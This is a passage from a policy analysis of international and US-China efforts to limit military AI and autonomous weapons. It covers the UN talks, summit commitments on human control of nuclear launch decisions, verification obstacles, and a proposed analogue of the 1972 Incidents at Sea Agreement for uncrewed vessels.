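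American support might still have mattered by leaving Russia more isolated, since governments sometimes give way rather than block a text alone. But isolation does not always stop Russia, which was alone in blocking the final document of the 2022 review conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Løvold holds both countries responsible for weakening the text, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blames opposition from both. Løvold favours a treaty, but Løvold's account of the final hours is detailed and consistent with the other reports. The United States probably helped to weaken the mandate, though no evidence shows that a different American policy would have produced a binding one.

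China has shown no sign of reacting to American deregulation either. It abstained from votes on autonomous weapons in three successive years, under both Biden and Trump. Løvold's account of the last night does not name China among the states that weakened the text. China's definition of these weapons could make a future treaty nearly meaningless, but the talks have not yet reached the stage where the definition would decide the result.

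Trump's policies may have had a larger effect on REAIM, where no country has a veto and a text's value depends mostly on who endorses it. About 60 countries endorsed each of the first two texts. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the text, and the United States did not for the first time. Some allies may have followed the United States or decided that a voluntary text was not worth much without the two main military powers. The A Coruña text also differed from the earlier ones, so the American refusal may not explain the whole drop.

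American deregulation could do more harm to voluntary agreements in the future. Washington once presented Directive 3000.09 as a model for other states, and the Political Declaration relies on governments applying their own rules honestly. Other countries have less reason to trust such promises now that Trump has repealed some American restrictions and ordered a rewrite of the directive. This is an inference, as no one has measured how doubts about American credibility affect other governments' policies.

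### How other states have responded

More states came to support a treaty while American support for UN texts fell. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries were ready to negotiate from the rolling text in September 2025, and that more than 70 were ready a year later. On 22 October 2026, an Irish-led group of 50 states, including France and Germany, asked for a strict negotiating mandate.

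Counts of a treaty's supporters vary because they measure different commitments. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, counted 98 states at the Geneva conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites the coalition's wider figure of 130 countries that support a binding instrument. The 163 votes in the First Committee are better documented, but a vote for negotiations does not commit a government to accept the resulting treaty.

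Support is also less reliable among countries that feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all voted for the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, but all abstained in 2024, before Trump's second term began. Of the six, only Poland still abstained in 2025. The voting records don't include reasons, but all six countries have a pressing interest in deterring or fighting Russia, and Ukraine depends heavily on drones.

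Løvold argues that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Governments disappointed by CCW talks have done this before, negotiating separate treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, China and Russia joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set clear standards, discourage suppliers and put pressure on countries that stayed out. But this approach has limits. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty in 2025, citing the threat from Russia.

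Britain did not back the Irish-led statement, but on 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. None of these subjects is specifically military, so a government could accept human oversight of AI in general while disagreeing about whether a soldier must approve each attack.

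The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the compact could reach all three, but the group also works by consensus. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November, two days before the Geneva decision, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His position leaves some room for a voluntary compact but very little for a binding one.

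## Can the United States and China still agree limits with each other?

The United States and China can still agree on short promises about military AI and on ways to warn each other of accidents. They have not agreed on any limit that either side could verify. Direct talks have an advantage over UN forums because no third country can block them and they can address dangers specific to the two militaries, such as a drone collision near Taiwan. But direct talks stop easily when relations worsen.

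### The record since 2023

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, California | Agreement to hold government talks on AI | Led to one round of talks |
| May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | Exchange of views, no joint statement | Lapsed; no second round is known |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Promise of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Never publicly withdrawn, but no rules for applying it are known |
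| October 2025 | Trump and Xi, South Korea | None announced; the deal concerned trade | – |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | No explicit AI commitment | – |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | A new AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Agreed, but with few public details |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | An American official described a promise to involve humans in military decisions | No agreed text is known |

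At the Geneva talks, the two sides disagreed about what they were there to discuss. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. Each government then published its own account.

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear promise was a political statement and does not legally bind either country. Trump has since repealed the American framework that required a human role in nuclear decisions, but he has not disowned the Lima promise.

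Trump's first meetings with Xi in his second term added little on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl, rare earths and American chip makers. After the Beijing summit, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither side's account explicitly mentioned technology competition, though the leaders had touched on AI.

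The September agreement is the best documented result of the Trump–Xi meetings. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments that match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The two sides set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) described a first session that had just taken place, which suggests that the two governments started a new process instead of reviving the Geneva one. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced another round for November. It is unclear whether that round took place.

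It is much less certain that Trump and Xi reached an agreement on military AI in Shenzhen. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention military AI or attribute any view on AI to Trump. In a declaration issued the same day, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention AI.

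Bessent also described the promise in three different ways in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally to launching a "major military operation". A promise covering every decision would prevent a drone from choosing a target by itself, but one covering only the launch of a major operation would let a president order an attack and leave every later choice of target to machines. The narrow version would permit autonomous weapons that pass the Pentagon's senior review, as well as China's Atlas drone swarm. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

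### Why nuclear command came first

Both countries would suffer if a machine started a nuclear war by mistake, whichever of them owned it. In most other military uses of AI, either side can hope to gain by moving faster than the other. A leader who lets software launch nuclear weapons gains little and gives up the most important decision a leader can make.

The promise is also narrow. It covers only the decision to launch nuclear weapons and does not require either military to change its drones, planning software or intelligence systems. Neither country is known to have planned to let AI make that decision, so neither gave up a capability it wanted. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022.

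GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported that Beijing had resisted nuclear arms talks for months and had avoided a public declaration on AI before agreeing to this statement. In July 2024, China suspended arms-control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. China has far fewer warheads than the United States and has long worried that nuclear talks would lead to limits on its growing arsenal. A statement about AI let it promise restraint without discussing how many warheads it had.

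### What the nuclear promise leaves out

A person can control the decision to launch and still depend on a machine for the facts, so a president could order a launch because of a false warning without breaking the Lima promise. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the alarm. An AI warning system might make fewer such mistakes, but it might also combine several sources into a single high-confidence conclusion that an officer could not check in a few minutes.

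Time pressure makes the problem worse. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on China, the PLA is working towards a posture that would let it launch a counterattack after detecting incoming missiles but before they land. The United States has long had that option. Leaders on both sides could have only minutes to question a warning.

The promise does not cover targeting either. AI that finds mobile missile launchers or submarines could make a country fear losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike, and that fear might lead it to use them early in a crisis. The PLA has asked suppliers for better ways to find American submarines, and both militaries would see such tools as ordinary intelligence work. A limit on them would therefore require each side to give up something it wants, which the limit on launch decisions did not. The Senate's proposed ban on AI launch decisions would put the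 American half of the promise into law, but it would not cover warning or targeting either.

### Obstacles to broader limits

**Inspecting software.** New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile. But an inspector looking at a drone could not see whether it needed human approval to attack. Engineers can give a program a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and use it later to check that nobody has changed the file. The hash doesn't show how the program will behave in combat, however, and the owner could install another version after the inspectors leave. Close inspection would also show a rival how to fool the system, so neither military is likely to allow it.

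Dual-use AI models are harder to count than missiles, because anyone with an open-weight model can copy it within minutes, whereas missiles need factories, launchers and bases that satellites can photograph. The same model might also summarise medical records in a hospital and intelligence reports in a command post. Governments could try to count advanced chips instead, since large data centres are hard to hide. That might help verify a limit on training frontier models, but it would reveal little about drones that run small models on ordinary chips.

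Chinese secrecy would make an agreement to keep existing safeguards hard to verify. China has published no detailed rules on autonomous weapons, so American officials would have no baseline for judging whether the PLA was keeping, tightening or ignoring its rules. They might also fear that the deal would restrain only the United States, because Congress, the courts and the press can expose American violations, and no comparable institution could expose Chinese ones.

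Chinese negotiators have reason to doubt an American promise that rests only on Pentagon policy. American officials can quickly waive or repeal many of the Pentagon's internal rules and have no duty to tell Beijing, so the promise could lapse without China's knowledge.

**Export controls and sanctions.** On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule limiting Chinese companies' large-scale use of advanced American computing through data centres abroad. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the summit produced no new agreement on advanced technology. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the rule among the threats to better relations. Sanctions have blocked military contact more directly, as in 2023, when China refused a meeting between the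 two countries' defence chiefs, citing American sanctions on its minister, Li Shangfu.

Trade restrictions do not always prevent talks. The United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023, and Biden and Xi still agreed a month later to discuss AI. The controls are a bigger obstacle to a substantial bargain than to talks. China might want better access to chips in return for limits on its weapons, but American officials fear those chips would help the PLA build the systems that the United States wants to limit.

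### Proposals that might work

The incident channel is the most advanced proposal. Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its AI models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel, what would happen after an alert, or whether a malfunctioning military drone would count as an incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, which could cover the drone case.

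Either government may leave a call on a hotline unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, argue for regular contact before an emergency. The two sides could test the channel by making unannounced calls and recording how long each side takes to reply. They could not verify that a government had reported every incident, because a country may want to hide an accident that reveals a weakness.

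Advance notice of tests would reduce the risk that one side mistakes an experiment for an attack. China gave Washington some notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Satellites can detect a missile launch, so a country that promises notice and fails to give it will probably be caught. The same check could work for a large drone exercise at sea, but not for a software test in a laboratory. An agreement would need to define the tests it covers by what others can observe, such as the number of drones and the area they use.

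Encounters between uncrewed vehicles may be the best subject for detailed rules. In December 2016, the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later. Nobody was hurt, but a similar seizure could be more dangerous if armed vessels nearby were set to protect the drone automatically. In 2014 and 2015, the two militaries agreed on non-binding rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, which they could extend to drones. Each side could use radar tracks, video and radio recordings to check how the other's vehicles behaved without examining their software.

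Shared testing standards would be harder to verify. Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could start by running the same test on an open-weight model and comparing results. This would confirm that both understood the method, but not that either used it on a secret military system. The exchange could still help if engineers on both sides learned about a common fault and fixed it for their own reasons.

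Track 2 talks, in which experts meet unofficially, need no verification because they commit nobody to anything. Researchers from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have discussed AI and national security since 2019 and compared definitions of key terms. Such talks let participants test ideas that officials cannot yet endorse. Their influence is hard to measure, and Chinese participants may not know the PLA's internal rules or be free to discuss them. The pressure on American universities to end Chinese partnerships could also leave fewer people who know each other well enough to speak frankly.

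### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

American and Soviet warships followed each other closely in the 1960s, and their crews sometimes manoeuvred to force the other side to give way. Pilots flew low over ships and pretended to attack. In May 1967, the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks the following year, and US Navy Secretary John Warner and the Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

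The rules limited how ships and aircraft behaved, but not how many each country had. The table pairs the main rules with versions the United States and China could try for uncrewed vessels.

| Rule in 1972 | Possible rule for uncrewed vessels |
|---|---|
| Keep well clear of other ships to avoid collisions | Program vessels to keep a minimum distance, even after losing contact with their operators |
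| Do not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships | Extend the ban to attack runs by single drones and swarms |
| Use agreed signals to show what a ship intends to do | Broadcast that a vessel is uncrewed, and have an operator ready to answer the radio |
| Normally give three to five days' notice of actions that endanger ships or aircraft | Give notice of large drone exercises |
| Exchange information on incidents and meet every year | Compare recordings of dangerous encounters |

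The agreement needed no inspectors because each crew could see what the other ship did. Naval officers reviewed complaints at the annual meetings, largely out of public view, and kept meeting during the tense early 1980s. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not end. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the Americans' right to sail there.

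A similar disagreement would weaken an American–Chinese version. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies both operated around the world, so each wanted protection from the other. Today most dangerous encounters happen near China, where Beijing objects to American surveillance and claims much of the South China Sea. Beijing could see safety rules as permission for the patrols it wants to stop. China has also been willing to suspend maritime safety meetings over a dispute, as it did in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. Many of the vessels that confront foreign ships in the area belong to China's coast guard or maritime militia, so an agreement between navies alone would not cover them.

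A commander may accept a collision if the only loss would be a cheap uncrewed vessel, whereas a captain in 1972 had a crew to protect and could be disciplined for recklessness. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and crew, so lawyers disagree about whether an uncrewed vessel has a warship's rights. After a collision, investigators might struggle to tell a deliberate order from a software fault.

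Rules modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement could make collisions between drones less likely, but they would not limit the software that advises commanders. Such rules depend on each side being able to see what the other does. A Chinese captain can see an American drone boat come too close, but not a model that ranks targets in a command centre or an algorithm that raises a false nuclear alarm.
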